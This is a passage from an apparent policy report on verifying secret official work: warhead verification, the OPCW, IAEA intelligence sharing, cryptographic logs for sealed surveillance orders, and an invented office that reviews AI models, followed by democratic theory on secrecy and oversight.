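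Britain and Norway worked on such a device together. Each country built a prototype from a jointly agreed design, with a gamma-ray detector and a control unit that showed a green light if the device detected fissile material and a red light if it did not (Hoibraten, 2011). In June 2009 they tested both prototypes at a mock dismantlement facility in Norway, using a cobalt-60 source in place of plutonium. They swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear state and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons (UK-Norway Initiative, 2010).

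The two countries built a second system in 2010. *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* describes later work on the harder question of whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. Weapons-grade plutonium has a much higher ratio than most plutonium from power reactors.

According to a UK government account of the project, both sides must fully trust the barrier. The host fears that the device will store the readings, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged the light. The host will not let the inspector open the device after it has measured a real warhead. One remedy is to build five identical devices, let the inspector pick one at random for the measurement, and take the other four apart. If the host has rigged one device, there is a one in five chance that the inspector picks it for the measurement and does not discover the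 rigging. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspector is sure to take apart at least one of them.

Britain and Norway are allies, so their exercises could not show whether the method would work against a partner determined to cheat. *The Disarmament Laboratory* (2019), a study of the British research, treats the work as both diplomacy and science.

### Comparing warheads without seeing inside them

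In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that hides the readings without electronics. Their paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, adapts zero-knowledge proofs to physical objects. The method shows that an item matches a genuine warhead without revealing anything else about either.

The inspector fires neutrons through the item at a set of detectors. Each detector contains tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. If the item were not there, each detector would gain about 1,000 bubbles. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with the number of bubbles that a genuine warhead would prevent:

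| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bubbles loaded beforehand | 700 | 450 |
| Added through a genuine warhead | 300 | 550 |
| **Total for a genuine warhead** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Added through a fake | 400 | 550 |
| **Total for the fake** | **1,100** | **1,000** |

The inspector sees about 1,000 bubbles in every detector if the warhead is genuine, and learns nothing about its shape or materials. The counts vary randomly by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so a reading of 1,100 would be suspicious. The host also randomly varies the number of bubbles preloaded into each detector, so that the amount of variation does not reveal how many bubbles came from the test.

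The host could load the detectors so that a fake warhead passes. To deter this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors that it says are identical, and the inspector chooses which set to use on the suspect item and which on a warhead known to be genuine. A host that rigged one set has a 50% chance of being caught, because the rigged set would give the wrong total if used on the genuine warhead. The chance of escaping detection in five such tests is about 3%.

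Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and d'Errico built a version in 2016 and used it to compare arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes. Two years later, Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian at MIT tested a different method. It uses high-energy photons to identify particular isotopes, and a metal foil of secret composition to disguise the result. The method distinguished a stand-in for a warhead from hoax objects. Neither team used a real warhead.

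Both methods need a reference warhead that everyone accepts as genuine. Inspectors might get one by choosing a warhead at random from a deployed missile. An honest mistake can also reveal secrets. If the host places a genuine warhead slightly out of line, the totals will differ from 1,000 in a pattern that depends on the warhead's design.

The approach would also make it easier to check the inspecting body. Inspectors whose readings contain secrets can publish only their conclusion. A list of totals close to 1,000 contains no secrets, so the body could publish all of them, and any state could check its conclusion against them. Outsiders would still need evidence that the totals came from the warhead in question, which probably means letting observers from rival states attend the inspection.

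### How the chemical weapons organisation protects secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has protected inspection data since 1997. Its inspectors visit military sites and commercial chemical plants, so a leak could help a foreign army or a business rival. OPCW (2008) lists three levels of classified information: Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected. The level depends on how much disclosure could harm a state, a company, a person or the organisation itself, and on how much advantage it could give someone else.

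OPCW staff may see only what their work requires. They sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. If one of them leaks information, the director-general can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW itself is not liable for leaks by its staff.

A Confidentiality Commission settles disputes between a member state and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) over a leak. The OPCW's *Operating Procedures of the Confidentiality Commission* (1997) records that the conference of member states appointed the commission's 20 members. Citizens who think the OPCW has revealed too little have no equivalent body to complain to. The OPCW may publish general information about its work if member states approve, and information about a particular state if that state consents.

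The rules came under strain after an attack on the Syrian town of Douma in 2018. In 2019 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. Leaked internal documents then showed that some people who had worked on the investigation disputed its findings. An inquiry commissioned by the director-general concluded that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality. A separate OPCW team reinforced the original finding in 2023 and blamed the Syrian air force. But outsiders learned of the dissent only through leaks, and could not read the full evidence to judge how much it mattered. A rule letting dissenting inspectors publish a short statement, after a check for secrets, would have been better for both sides.

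### Why secrecy can bring in more evidence

Governments may give less evidence to an international body that publishes everything. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that governments often know about another state's violations but keep quiet because revealing the evidence would expose a spy or a surveillance method. A body that can use the evidence without spreading it gives them a way to report violations without that exposure.

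They tested this on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, using new data on the intelligence that states gave the agency and on all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that after the agency improved its protection of secrets, states shared more intelligence and there were then fewer suspected nuclear facilities. In a well-known case, the United States gave the agency satellite images of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The agency demanded a special inspection in 1993, and North Korea refused.

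The agency improved its protection of secrets in the years after the Gulf War and the end of the Cold War, when it also gained stronger inspection powers, so the effect of secrecy is hard to isolate. Carnegie and Carson also warn that states with good intelligence services gain influence because they choose what to share, and that outsiders cannot tell what they held back. An AI body that relied on American satellite images might investigate America's rivals more thoroughly than its friends. The body could reduce this risk by publishing how many of its investigations began with a tip from a member state.

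### Who would check an AI verifier?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would set up a technical body whose work both the United States and China could check. The body would pass them everything it received or produced, including inspection results, and each would run its own verification using its intelligence agencies. The two rivals would quickly notice if the body invented or ignored a violation. But each would also see the inspection results from the other's sites, which brings back the trade-off between transparency and security. Smaller members would depend on what the two powers chose to tell them.

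The body's staff would face criminal penalties for leaks, which could deter them from revealing a cover-up. On whistleblowers, the draft says that states may need a further agreement to ensure that the law recognises whistleblowing about AI as a cause of persecution.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes using a device attached to AI chips as the trusted third party. The device would confirm, without revealing technical details, that a state had followed the rules. Its design would be open source, so citizens with the right skills could look for flaws, but they could not confirm that a factory had followed the design or that nobody had tampered with the device since. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat such checks.

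*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version in which the device only verifies compliance, and other states retaliate if a state breaks the rules or stops providing proof. Citizens might then not hear of a suspected violation until the retaliation began. They could test public AI products themselves, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that this would not reveal secret uses, such as a large disinformation operation.

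*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a domestic proposal, recommends that the overseer of private AI verifiers avoid conflicts of interest by not carrying out evaluations itself. The overseer should recheck a mix of randomly chosen cases, cases with serious consequences, and cases that drew credible complaints. An international agreement could give this job to a panel with reviewers from rival states. Each reviewer could publicly sign or refuse to sign the international body's yearly statement, so citizens would at least know whether rivals who had seen the evidence agreed. The signatures would mean little if both rivals had broken the limits and preferred to keep quiet.

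The public statement should also have an expiry date. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that changes to an AI system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. An international body could publish those assumptions, such as that no member has opened a large new data centre since the last inspection, so that anyone with satellite images could help check them.

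### The unwritten US–China understanding

On 20 November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, also quotes him saying, more narrowly, that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The broader version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the narrower one might not.

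Neither government has put the agreement in a written statement. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how they would enforce it. The American, Chinese and Russian leaders did issue a joint statement on nuclear risks after the Shenzhen meeting.

Earlier agreements gave outsiders more information. In 2024 the White House said that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments published the terms of a new AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are almost identical, although the US promised the next talks "by" November and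 China promised them "in" November.

Outsiders know the military understanding only through Bessent's two versions of it. They cannot tell which decisions it covers, whether China agreed to the same terms, or what would count as a violation. A published text would have let citizens ask their own government whether it was keeping a specific promise, though it would not have shown whether a human approved each strike.

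## A complete design worked through: from court surveillance orders to AI model reviews

To check a secret body's work, outsiders need its records, proofs and totals to work together. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that combines them for American courts that approve electronic surveillance, and reports how fast it ran. An office that reviews AI models could adapt the design, but it would lack the independent judge on whom the court version depends.

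### Orders that stay sealed

American investigators who want a suspect's emails or phone records often ask a judge for an order under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. If the judge agrees, the investigators take the order to a company such as Google, which either hands over the data or contests the order. The judge usually seals the order, which hides it from the public, and often forbids the company to tell the customer, because a suspect who knew could destroy evidence. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts.

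Seals are supposed to be temporary, but Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge in Houston from 2004 to 2018, found requests in his courthouse still sealed after more than 15 years. In The Markup's *Fighting Government Secrecy About Surveillance* (2021), he estimated that 99% of initially sealed orders stayed sealed forever. Few people could or would appeal, because the customer did not know about the order, the company saved money by cooperating, and an agency had a reason to appeal only when a judge refused its request. Higher courts therefore gave magistrates almost no guidance. Agencies could also take their requests to whichever judge was most likely to agree.

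Smith's 2012 article *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered* argues that these orders were more secret than the work of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. He proposed giving each order a public cover sheet stating the kind of data, the suspected crime, the length of the seal and the reason for it, but not the target. Citizens could then count the orders and ask to see each one when its seal expired.

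A cover sheet would not show whether investigators asked the company only for what the judge had approved. Frankle and colleagues tried to make that visible too.

### Who posts what

They began with a *threat model*, a list of the ways each party might misbehave, and then decided what each party should post to an append-only log.

| Party | How it might misbehave | What it posts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Follows the procedure, but may forget to unseal orders or pry into other courts' work | A commitment to each order, the date its seal expires, and as much of the cover sheet as the court allows |
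| Agency | May forge an order or ask for too much | A commitment to each request, and a proof that it matches an order |
| Company | May hand over too much, or hand over data without an order | A commitment to the data it supplies, and a proof that the order covers it |
| Public | May include criminals looking for signs of an investigation | Nothing |

Forged orders are a real danger. In 2016 authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

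Suppose a judge allows the FBI to obtain one customer's emails:

1. The judge signs the order and posts a commitment to it, with the date the seal expires.
2. The FBI posts a commitment to its request, with a zero-knowledge proof that the email address in the request is the one in the order.
3. The FBI sends the company the order, the request and the random number that opens its commitment. The company checks the judge's signature and confirms that the request is the one the FBI posted.
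4. The company supplies the emails. It also posts a commitment to them and a proof that the order covers them, without giving its name.
5. When the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the order. The judge can refuse, but the public will know that an order exists and that the judge is withholding it.

The Brooklyn prosecutor would have failed at the second step, because no judge had posted a commitment that matched the forged order.

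The proof in the second step reveals which order the FBI is using. In a district with little crime, news that a particular judge had approved surveillance might be enough to warn a gang. The FBI can instead prove that its request matches one of several hundred recent orders without revealing which one, and a judge can sign as an unnamed member of a larger group of judges.

### How fast it ran

The courts would also publish statistics, using multiparty computation so that no court has to show its figures to another. These would include totals, such as the number of orders sent to Google, and threshold counts, such as how many judges issued more than ten orders to Google.

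A calculation that needed all of the roughly 900 federal judges online would stop if one dropped out, so Frankle and colleagues used the hierarchy of the courts. Each judge splits a figure into twelve shares and sends one to each of the twelve regional appeals courts, whose servers do the calculation. The figures stay secret as long as at least one of the twelve courts runs its server honestly and keeps it secure.

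| Way of computing a total | Judges | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two organisations that promise not to collude, as in the Boston pay study | 400 | Just under 75 seconds |
| All the judges together | 300 | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Twelve appeals courts | 1,000 | Under 20 seconds |

Threshold counts were far slower. The largest took tens of minutes, but courts that publish figures twice a year could wait that long. Using the twelve courts still helped, because they could handle nearly 250 judges in the time 35 judges needed on their own.

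These times come from a simulation in which the judges were separate processes on a single 16-core computer and their figures were random numbers in the hundreds. The time for the twelve-court version doesn't include sending the shares. Real courts would communicate over the internet, which would be slower, as the Estonian researchers found with their student and tax records. But even if the 1,000-judge total took a hundred times as long, it would be ready in about half an hour.

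The zero-knowledge proofs were practical too. Each was 287 bytes long and took between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make.

| What the proof shows | Time to check | Size of the verifying key |
|---|---|---|
| The agency knows what is in its commitment | A few milliseconds | 10.6 kilobytes |
| The request matches a particular order | A few milliseconds | 20.8 kilobytes |
| The request matches one of 100 orders | 40 milliseconds | 1.0 megabyte |
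| The request matches one of 1,000 orders | 338 milliseconds | 10.2 megabytes |

The proofs the team built and timed can show only that two hidden texts are the same, such as the email address in an order and in a request. They would not catch a company that supplied ten years of a customer's emails under an order for one year. The full design calls for a proof that would catch this, and the software could handle one in principle. But the longest text in the tests was 1,232 bytes, much smaller than a mailbox.

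### Collusion, and a second design

Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that no technology can force the log to match what happened, so they rely partly on the parties watching each other. If the FBI posts one request and sends the company another, the company can tell the judge, and the FBI can likewise report a company that posts nothing. But if the two collude, they can leave the log empty or fill it with false entries that agree. The last safeguard is then the trial, where a judge could refuse evidence that has no matching entries in the log. But as MIT News' *Holding law-enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* points out, many investigations never lead to charges, so they would escape this check.

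*SAMPL*, a rival design published in 2019 by Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues, cites a real case of such cooperation. The Justice Department's inspector general found that phone company employees had given the FBI records in response to spoken or emailed requests, without legal process, because they believed the requests concerned major counterterrorism investigations.

Panwar and colleagues also doubt that a company would report an agency that could retaliate. They add an "enforcer", perhaps the same inspector general, who must check that every request and reply concerns the right account and dates before forwarding it. The enforcer sees only a pseudonym and encrypted emails, so it does not learn who the customer is or what they wrote. In a test on four desktop computers with invented data, the cryptographic checks on 50 days of email for 30 people took just under ten seconds.

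SAMPL can therefore stop an excessive request before the company answers it, while the earlier design leaves a record for others to examine. But everyone has to trust the enforcer, and customers' software has to sign their stored emails in batches. SAMPL also assumes that the agency and the company do not communicate without the enforcer's knowledge, so it would not have stopped the phone company employees.

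### What the courts did instead

No court is known to have adopted either system. In 2018 Frankle and colleagues at MIT were exploring a prototype with federal judges, but their project page lists only the paper.

Some courts have taken a simpler step and counted their orders. In Seattle, a newspaper's lawsuit led to a two-year pilot in which the federal court tracked surveillance applications and published a report every six months. Before the lawsuit, even the court could not say how many applications it had received. EFF's *Court Report Provides New Details* (2020) gives the first count, 182 applications and orders in the first half of 2019. EFF, which represented the newspaper, noticed that 24 of them were "hybrid" orders, which combine two statutes and which, in EFF's view, no law explicitly authorises. A count by type was enough to raise a legal question, even though the orders stayed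 secret.

The federal court in Washington began publishing similar lists, with a six-month delay, after the journalist Jason Leopold asked it to unseal old orders. The court refused to release much more because of the work involved. An appeals court overturned that decision in *In the Matter of the Application of Jason Leopold* (Garland, 2020), ruling that the burden on staff can affect how and when a court releases a record, but not whether it does.

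U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) lists 1,735 wiretaps nationwide for 2025. Wiretaps intercept communications as they happen. No official statistics cover the most common kinds of surveillance, according to Senator Wyden's office's *Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a summary of a bill that would write much of Smith's proposal into law. The bill would require courts to list every order publicly, even a sealed one, with its date, its type, the suspected crime and the agency, according to his office's *Section by Section Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2026* (2026). Investigators would have to tell the judge if a company gave them data that the order did not cover. Wyden introduced the bill in February 2026, and Congress.wiki's *Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) had recorded no progress by May.

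Courts also have reason to be wary of new computer systems. After hackers breached the federal courts' filing system, a district in Virginia ordered lawyers to submit all sealed documents on paper, as Bloomberg Government's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* reports. Hackers who copied a log of commitments would not learn what the orders said. But judges would still have to securely store the orders and the random numbers that open the commitments.

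### An invented office that reviews 40 models a year

Frankle and colleagues suggest using their design for other secret work, such as clinical trials and defence spending. The invented example below applies it to AI.

Suppose a national office must approve advanced AI models before their developers release them. It reviews 40 models a year from eight developers. Each model takes a cyber test and passes if it scores below 60. The questions, scoring program, threshold and scores are secret.

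The surveillance design needs three changes. In the courts, a judge stands between the agency and the company, but this office sets the threshold, runs the test and makes the decision. The design must therefore guard against dishonesty by the office, as it does with the FBI. The office also holds all the scores, so it can add them up without multiparty computation. Finally, the office handles only 40 cases a year, so it doesn't have hundreds of cases among which to hide the one a proof concerns.

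The office and the developers follow these steps:

1. **Fixing the rules.** In December, the office posts commitments to next year's questions, scoring program and threshold. An inspector with clearance opens them privately and confirms that there is only one threshold. If the office later changes it, the new threshold applies only to models that developers submit after the change appears in the log.
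2. **Submission.** The developer posts a commitment to the model's hash under the next case number. The office posts its own commitment to the hash of the model it received, with a proof that the two hashes match.
3. **Testing.** A laboratory runs the test and signs the model's answers. The office posts a commitment to the score. A counter that the office cannot reset numbers each run, which exposes repeated attempts.
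4. **Decision.** The office posts a commitment to its decision, with a proof that the decision follows from the score and the threshold. The director may overrule the result, but the log then shows the word "exception" and a commitment to the director's reasons.
5. **Inspection.** At the end of the year, the inspector draws 21 cases at random and rescores them from the signed answers. This gives a 96% chance of including at least one if the office mishandled four of the 40. The inspector also reads every exception, and compares the number of logged runs with the laboratory's own computer records.
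6. **Opening.** Like a court's seal, each commitment has an expiry date, here five years after the decision. If the office fails to open one on time, everyone can see that it is late.

The proof in the fourth step should take little computing time. Frankle and colleagues mention "less than" proofs as a natural extension of their equality proofs, and these would also involve two main commitments. Even at a couple of minutes each, the 40 proofs would take less than an hour and a half.

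The annual report might look like this:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Models that developers logged as submitted | 40 |
| Models that the office logged as received | 40 |
| Approved because the score was below the threshold | 33 |
| Refused because it was not | 4 |
| Exceptions | 2 |
| Withdrawn by the developer | 1 |
| Changes to the threshold | 0 |
| Test runs in the log | 46 |
| Test runs in the laboratory's computer records | 46 |
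| Cases the inspector drew at random | 21 |
| Errors in those cases that changed a decision | 0 |
| Other errors in those cases | 3 |

Anyone can check the submissions, exceptions, threshold changes and logged runs against the log. The public has to trust the inspector for the laboratory's records and the errors. The report does not break down the results by developer, to avoid revealing whose models failed.

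### Five ways the office could fail

| Failure | Would the log reveal it? | Would a proof? | Would the inspector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrecorded review | Yes, if the developer logged the model | No | Perhaps, from the computer records |
| A threshold changed after the result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A favoured firm | Only if the office logged an exception | No | Perhaps |
| Collusion between the office and a developer | Only if someone looks for a missing approval | No | Perhaps |
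| An unlawful rule, faithfully applied | No | No | Only if asked to judge the rule |

Suppose the office tests a 41st model, dislikes the result and logs nothing. The developers' entries then add up to 41 and the office's to 40. Journalists found a much larger gap in California, where the law requires police to report geofence warrants (demands for data on every phone in an area). The Markup's *Thousands of Geofence Warrants Appear to Be Missing* (2021) reported that Google had counted 3,655 requests from agencies in the state between 2018 and 2020, while the state's database listed 41. A state spokesman said in Governing's *Geofence Warrants Missing from California DOJ Transparency Database* that local police supply the data and that the database covers only some of the warrants. The reporters found the gap without reading any warrants, but could not tell from the totals why each warrant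 was missing.

Both counts would miss a test of a model that no developer had submitted, so finding it would depend on the laboratory's computer records.

A threshold changed after the result is much easier to catch, because the commitment and the proof both bind the office to the threshold it set in December. A new threshold would appear in the log after the model's submission, and an exception would go to the inspector. The safeguard fails only if officials know the score before they set the threshold, for instance because the developer showed them its own test results in November.

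The office could favour a firm without changing the threshold. Its testers might spend three days trying to get attack code out of most models, but only an afternoon on the favoured firm's model. The low score would be genuine, and the proof would be valid. The inspector has only a 53% chance of drawing any particular case, and even then, rescoring the same answers would give the same score. But the inspector could quickly compare the laboratory's computer time for all 40 models and ask why one had so little.

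If the office and a developer collude, they can skip the review and log nothing, so both counts stay at 40. Once the developer releases the model, a customer who checks the log will find no approval. But if the developer uses the model only inside the company, nobody will look for an approval, just as no trial judge examines the evidence in an investigation that never leads to charges. None of the office's safeguards would reveal the skipped review. An employee would have to report it, or an inspector with the right to search the developer's computers would have to find it.

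The two could also log a weakened version of the model and release a stronger one. Customers could detect this swap only if the developer ran the model in a secure enclave.

An unlawful rule is even harder to detect, because everyone may be following it honestly. Suppose the law requires the office to test models with their safety training removed, since attackers may remove it. The office interprets the law differently, and its secret procedure leaves the training in place. Models refuse many requests in the test and score lower than they should. The office fixed the procedure in advance, every proof is valid, and an inspector who rescores the answers finds no errors.

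The inspector's job should include checking whether the rules are legal. But an inspector could get this wrong, as the surveillance court did when it read the government's interpretation of the Patriot Act and accepted it for years. The public might then learn of the mistake only when the commitments opened five years later. Garland traces the right to see court records to a democratic country's dislike of "secret law". The office could let the public judge this rule from the start by publishing the conditions of the test, which would not reveal the questions or the threshold.

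## Whether these tools give the public control or move trust elsewhere

Readers of the invented office's annual report must trust the inspector's count of errors. Every other tool for checking secret work also requires citizens to trust someone they have probably never met.

### Whom a citizen must still trust

| Tool | Whom the citizen must trust | To do what | Can the citizen turn to someone else? |
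|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only log | Officials who write the entries | Record every event truthfully | No |
| Cleared intermediary | The intermediary, and whoever appoints them | Report what they find, and pick someone independent | Only by changing the government |
| Second audit | The auditor | Recognise errors and count them honestly | Only if rivals appoint a second auditor |
| Trusted research environment | The data holder and the panel that approves projects | Load all the records, and admit unwelcome questions | Other researchers can apply, but the data holder stays the same |
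| Multiparty computation | The parties that supply and process the data | Enter true figures and not collude | Rarely |
| Secure enclave | The chip maker, and whoever guards the machine | Keep keys safe and attackers out | Sometimes, by using several makers' chips |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Cryptographers, and whoever supplies the inputs | Find flaws in the proof system, and supply true data | Yes for cryptographers, no for the inputs |
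| Published totals | Whoever defines the count | Choose a fair unit and leave nothing out | Only if someone else keeps a count |

Critics are partly right that these tools merely move trust, but some of the people who must then be trusted are easier to check than others. A citizen who doubts one cryptographer can listen to another, and cryptographers advance their careers by finding one another's mistakes. There is usually no such alternative to the inspector, because nobody else has clearance to read the files.

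Moving trust can also leave the public with less control. Voters can remove a minister who lies about a test result, but they have no such power over a foreign chip maker whose stolen key let someone forge the result.

Officials who supply the records are the hardest to replace, but combining tools can make citizens less dependent on them. In the hypothetical office, the laboratory signs the model's answers, so the citizen relies on two groups not to collude, rather than on one official to be honest.

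### Secrets the public has agreed to

Whether these tools are enough depends partly on what a democracy may hide from its citizens. *Democratic Secrecy*, a 1999 essay by the American political theorist Dennis Thompson, describes the problem. Some policies work only in secret, but citizens cannot hold officials to account for policies they know nothing about. Officials also can't ask the public to approve a particular secret, because asking would reveal it.

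Thompson's answer was that the public should be able to debate when secrecy is allowed, even if it cannot see what is kept secret. For an AI agency, this means citizens need not see the test questions, but they should be able to debate whether and for how long the agency may hide them, and who decides. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, calls this "second order publicity about first order secrecy", and suggests that Thompson also relied on an unstated assumption that citizens would consent to such secrets if someone could ask them.

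The American review scheme only partly meets Thompson's condition. A public order announced the classified tests, but the White House decided privately to withhold the framework. A cryptographic proof would not have fixed this, because it can show that officials followed a secret decision but not that outsiders had a chance to contest that decision.

Thompson's condition also fails if the public does not know that there is anything to debate, as happens with deep secrets, whose existence outsiders do not suspect. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen 2010) treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know of a secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. In Pozen's example, the CIA plans to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers makes the secret much shallower, although the public still knows nothing,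 because the lawyers have different training and duties and may try to stop the plan. By the same reasoning, an AI agency's inspector does more to make the agency's secrets shallower if they come from outside the small circle of people who test models.

Pozen recommends that officials disclose the types of action they take, their reasons and their legal authority, while keeping the details secret. He also points to Sweden, where government departments list their documents in an official register even when they withhold the contents. An append-only log of commitments is a stricter version of that register, because officials cannot quietly remove an entry.

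But he warns that disclosure rules may drive officials to hide things more deeply. A freedom-of-information request works only on records that someone knows to ask for, so officials have a reason to conceal that a record exists. A strict log could likewise encourage an AI agency's staff to settle awkward cases by telephone before opening a file. Outsiders would then know that ordinary secrets exist but be less likely to learn of the worst ones. A rule that voids unlogged approvals would remove only some of the temptation to avoid the log.

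Governments often defend secrecy by calling it necessary. Mokrosinska (2022), in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, accepts that some secrets are necessary but denies that this makes them democratically legitimate. Necessity is a poor limit on power, because each new emergency gives officials a reason to count more secrets as necessary. *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), a shorter statement of Mokrosinska's argument, gives the example of the British government's veto over the release of Cabinet minutes about the Iraq war. The law reserved the veto for exceptional cases, but the Information Commissioner observed that the most significant minutes would always count as exceptional.

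The essay calls an unauthorised secret *vindicated* if the public later has no reason to regret it, but that does not make the secret justified. This distinction supports giving commitments an expiry date, because the public can judge only what it gets to see. It also supports logging exceptions, as the invented office does. If two of 40 decisions are exceptions one year and 15 the next, legislators can challenge the practice without waiting for the files.

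### Overseers who are sworn to secrecy

In *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), the political theorist Rahul Sagar doubts that judges and lawmakers can control secrecy on the public's behalf. According to GIWPS's summary of the book, they often defer to the executive because they can't see the relevant information or judge how much harm its release would do. If a few legislators are allowed to see everything, citizens will begin to suspect them too, because, in Sagar's words quoted by Claremont Review of Books, "their own conduct as overseers is shielded from public view".

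Logging an inspector's work and testing the inspector with planted errors would partly answer this objection. But citizens could not see whether the inspector asked hard questions or gave in during a private meeting.

Sagar sees unauthorised disclosure as the remaining check. A review in New Statesman (2013) says he prefers whistleblowers, who reveal information under their own names, to anonymous leakers. An anonymous source may be serving a faction, and readers cannot judge the motive. But whistleblowers risk retaliation, so many people who could come forward stay silent or leak anonymously. Pozen thinks leaks are a poor substitute for disclosure rules because leaks are unreliable, incomplete and late. For instance, Edward Snowden's leak about the American phone records programme came seven years after the surveillance court first approved the programme.

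Commitments could make leaks more reliable. If an employee released a file together with its random number, anyone could check it against the log, and a forged file would not match. The employee could still leave out a second file that explained the first, although the log would show that other entries existed for the same case. Releasing the random number could also make the employee easier to identify if only a few people had it.

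*Democracy Declassified* (2014), by the political scientist Michael Colaresi, is more optimistic about official oversight. It argues that voters will support secret security policies if they expect to learn later whether leaders abused the secrecy. Leaders who expect to be found out also have a reason to behave. Colaresi finds that democracies with stronger oversight, including legislatures that can investigate, freedom-of-information laws and a free press, tend to do better in international disputes. These countries differ in many other ways, so oversight may not be the cause. His evidence also concerns conflicts between states, not technical regulators.

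Colaresi's argument supports opening an AI agency's files after a fixed time, but someone must be able to force the agency to open them. Delayed disclosure may also deter officials less in AI than in foreign policy, because after five years the model will be obsolete and the official who approved it may work for its developer. An agency could release its procedures after six months and its test questions only when they no longer help an attacker.

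A public can also choose in advance to let others oversee secrets on its behalf. Just Security's *Espionage Porn and Democratic Platitudes*, a reply to Sagar, accepts that Americans did this in the 1970s, when Congress set up intelligence committees and a secret surveillance court. It argues that the choice binds the public only while the system works as intended, and that after 2001 the court had to decide questions its designers had not planned for. An AI oversight law could allow for such changes by expiring after a few years, so that legislators would have to review the system before renewing it.

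### Germany's voting machines

Even a legislature that approves a checking system may not understand how it works. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) considered this problem after two citizens challenged the result of the 2005 federal election, in which some voters had used electronic voting machines made by the Dutch company Nedap.

A federal technical institute had examined sample voting machines, and local officials stored and checked the ones in use. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that someone with brief training could swap a machine's storage chip within five minutes. The interior ministry replied that paper elections carry similar risks and that the law could not require every citizen to be able to check every technical detail.

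The judges held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without special expert knowledge". Official testing, guarded storage and publication of the source code, which only specialists could assess, could not make up for the lack of such a check. The court did not decide whether the machines met the official security rules, but it noted that one software error could affect every machine at once. It suggested that a machine could also print each vote on paper for the voter to inspect, so that anyone could recount the papers later. The court found that the rules allowing the machines violated the constitution, but it let the 2005 result stand.

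This standard would rule out relying on most of the tools in the table for AI oversight. Few citizens can follow a zero-knowledge proof or a chip maker's attestation, and publishing the proof software would not help them any more than publishing the voting software would have. A flaw in a proof system could also make every proof worthless, just as a software error could corrupt every voting machine.

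There are good reasons not to apply the standard in full. The court tied it to elections because citizens hand power to the state through them, and every later official's authority depends on that step. An AI agency's approval of a model is much further removed from the vote, and citizens can, in principle, vote out the government responsible for it. The court also allowed exceptions for other constitutional interests. Postal voting, for example, takes place out of public view but lets more people vote.

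Defenders of technical tools add that people depend on experts all the time. Few passengers can inspect an aircraft, but they are protected because experts can check one another and those who keep making mistakes lose credibility. This argument supports zero-knowledge proofs, because a newspaper or an opposition party can hire any cryptographer to test one without anyone's permission. It does not apply well to secret inspections, where the public cannot choose the inspector or hear a second opinion on the evidence. Experts can also all miss the same error, for instance if they use the same faulty software library, so at least two teams should write checking programs independently.

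The judgment is still a useful guide to which steps an AI agency could make simple. The court saw no conflict between a secret ballot and a public count, because voters can keep their choices private while everyone watches the counting. An agency can likewise keep its test questions secret while publishing its case numbers. Anyone could then see that developers logged 41 models and the agency logged 40, or that a file due to open in March is still closed in June. These checks need no more mathematics than a recount, so a system whose most important evidence can be checked this way will depend less on experts.

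### Trust gained and trust deserved

The German judges wanted citizens to have *well-founded* trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill makes a similar distinction in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*. She argues that societies should help people to trust the trustworthy, meaning those who are honest, competent and reliable, and to distrust the rest. They should not simply try to increase trust, because trusting a dishonest institution is a mistake.

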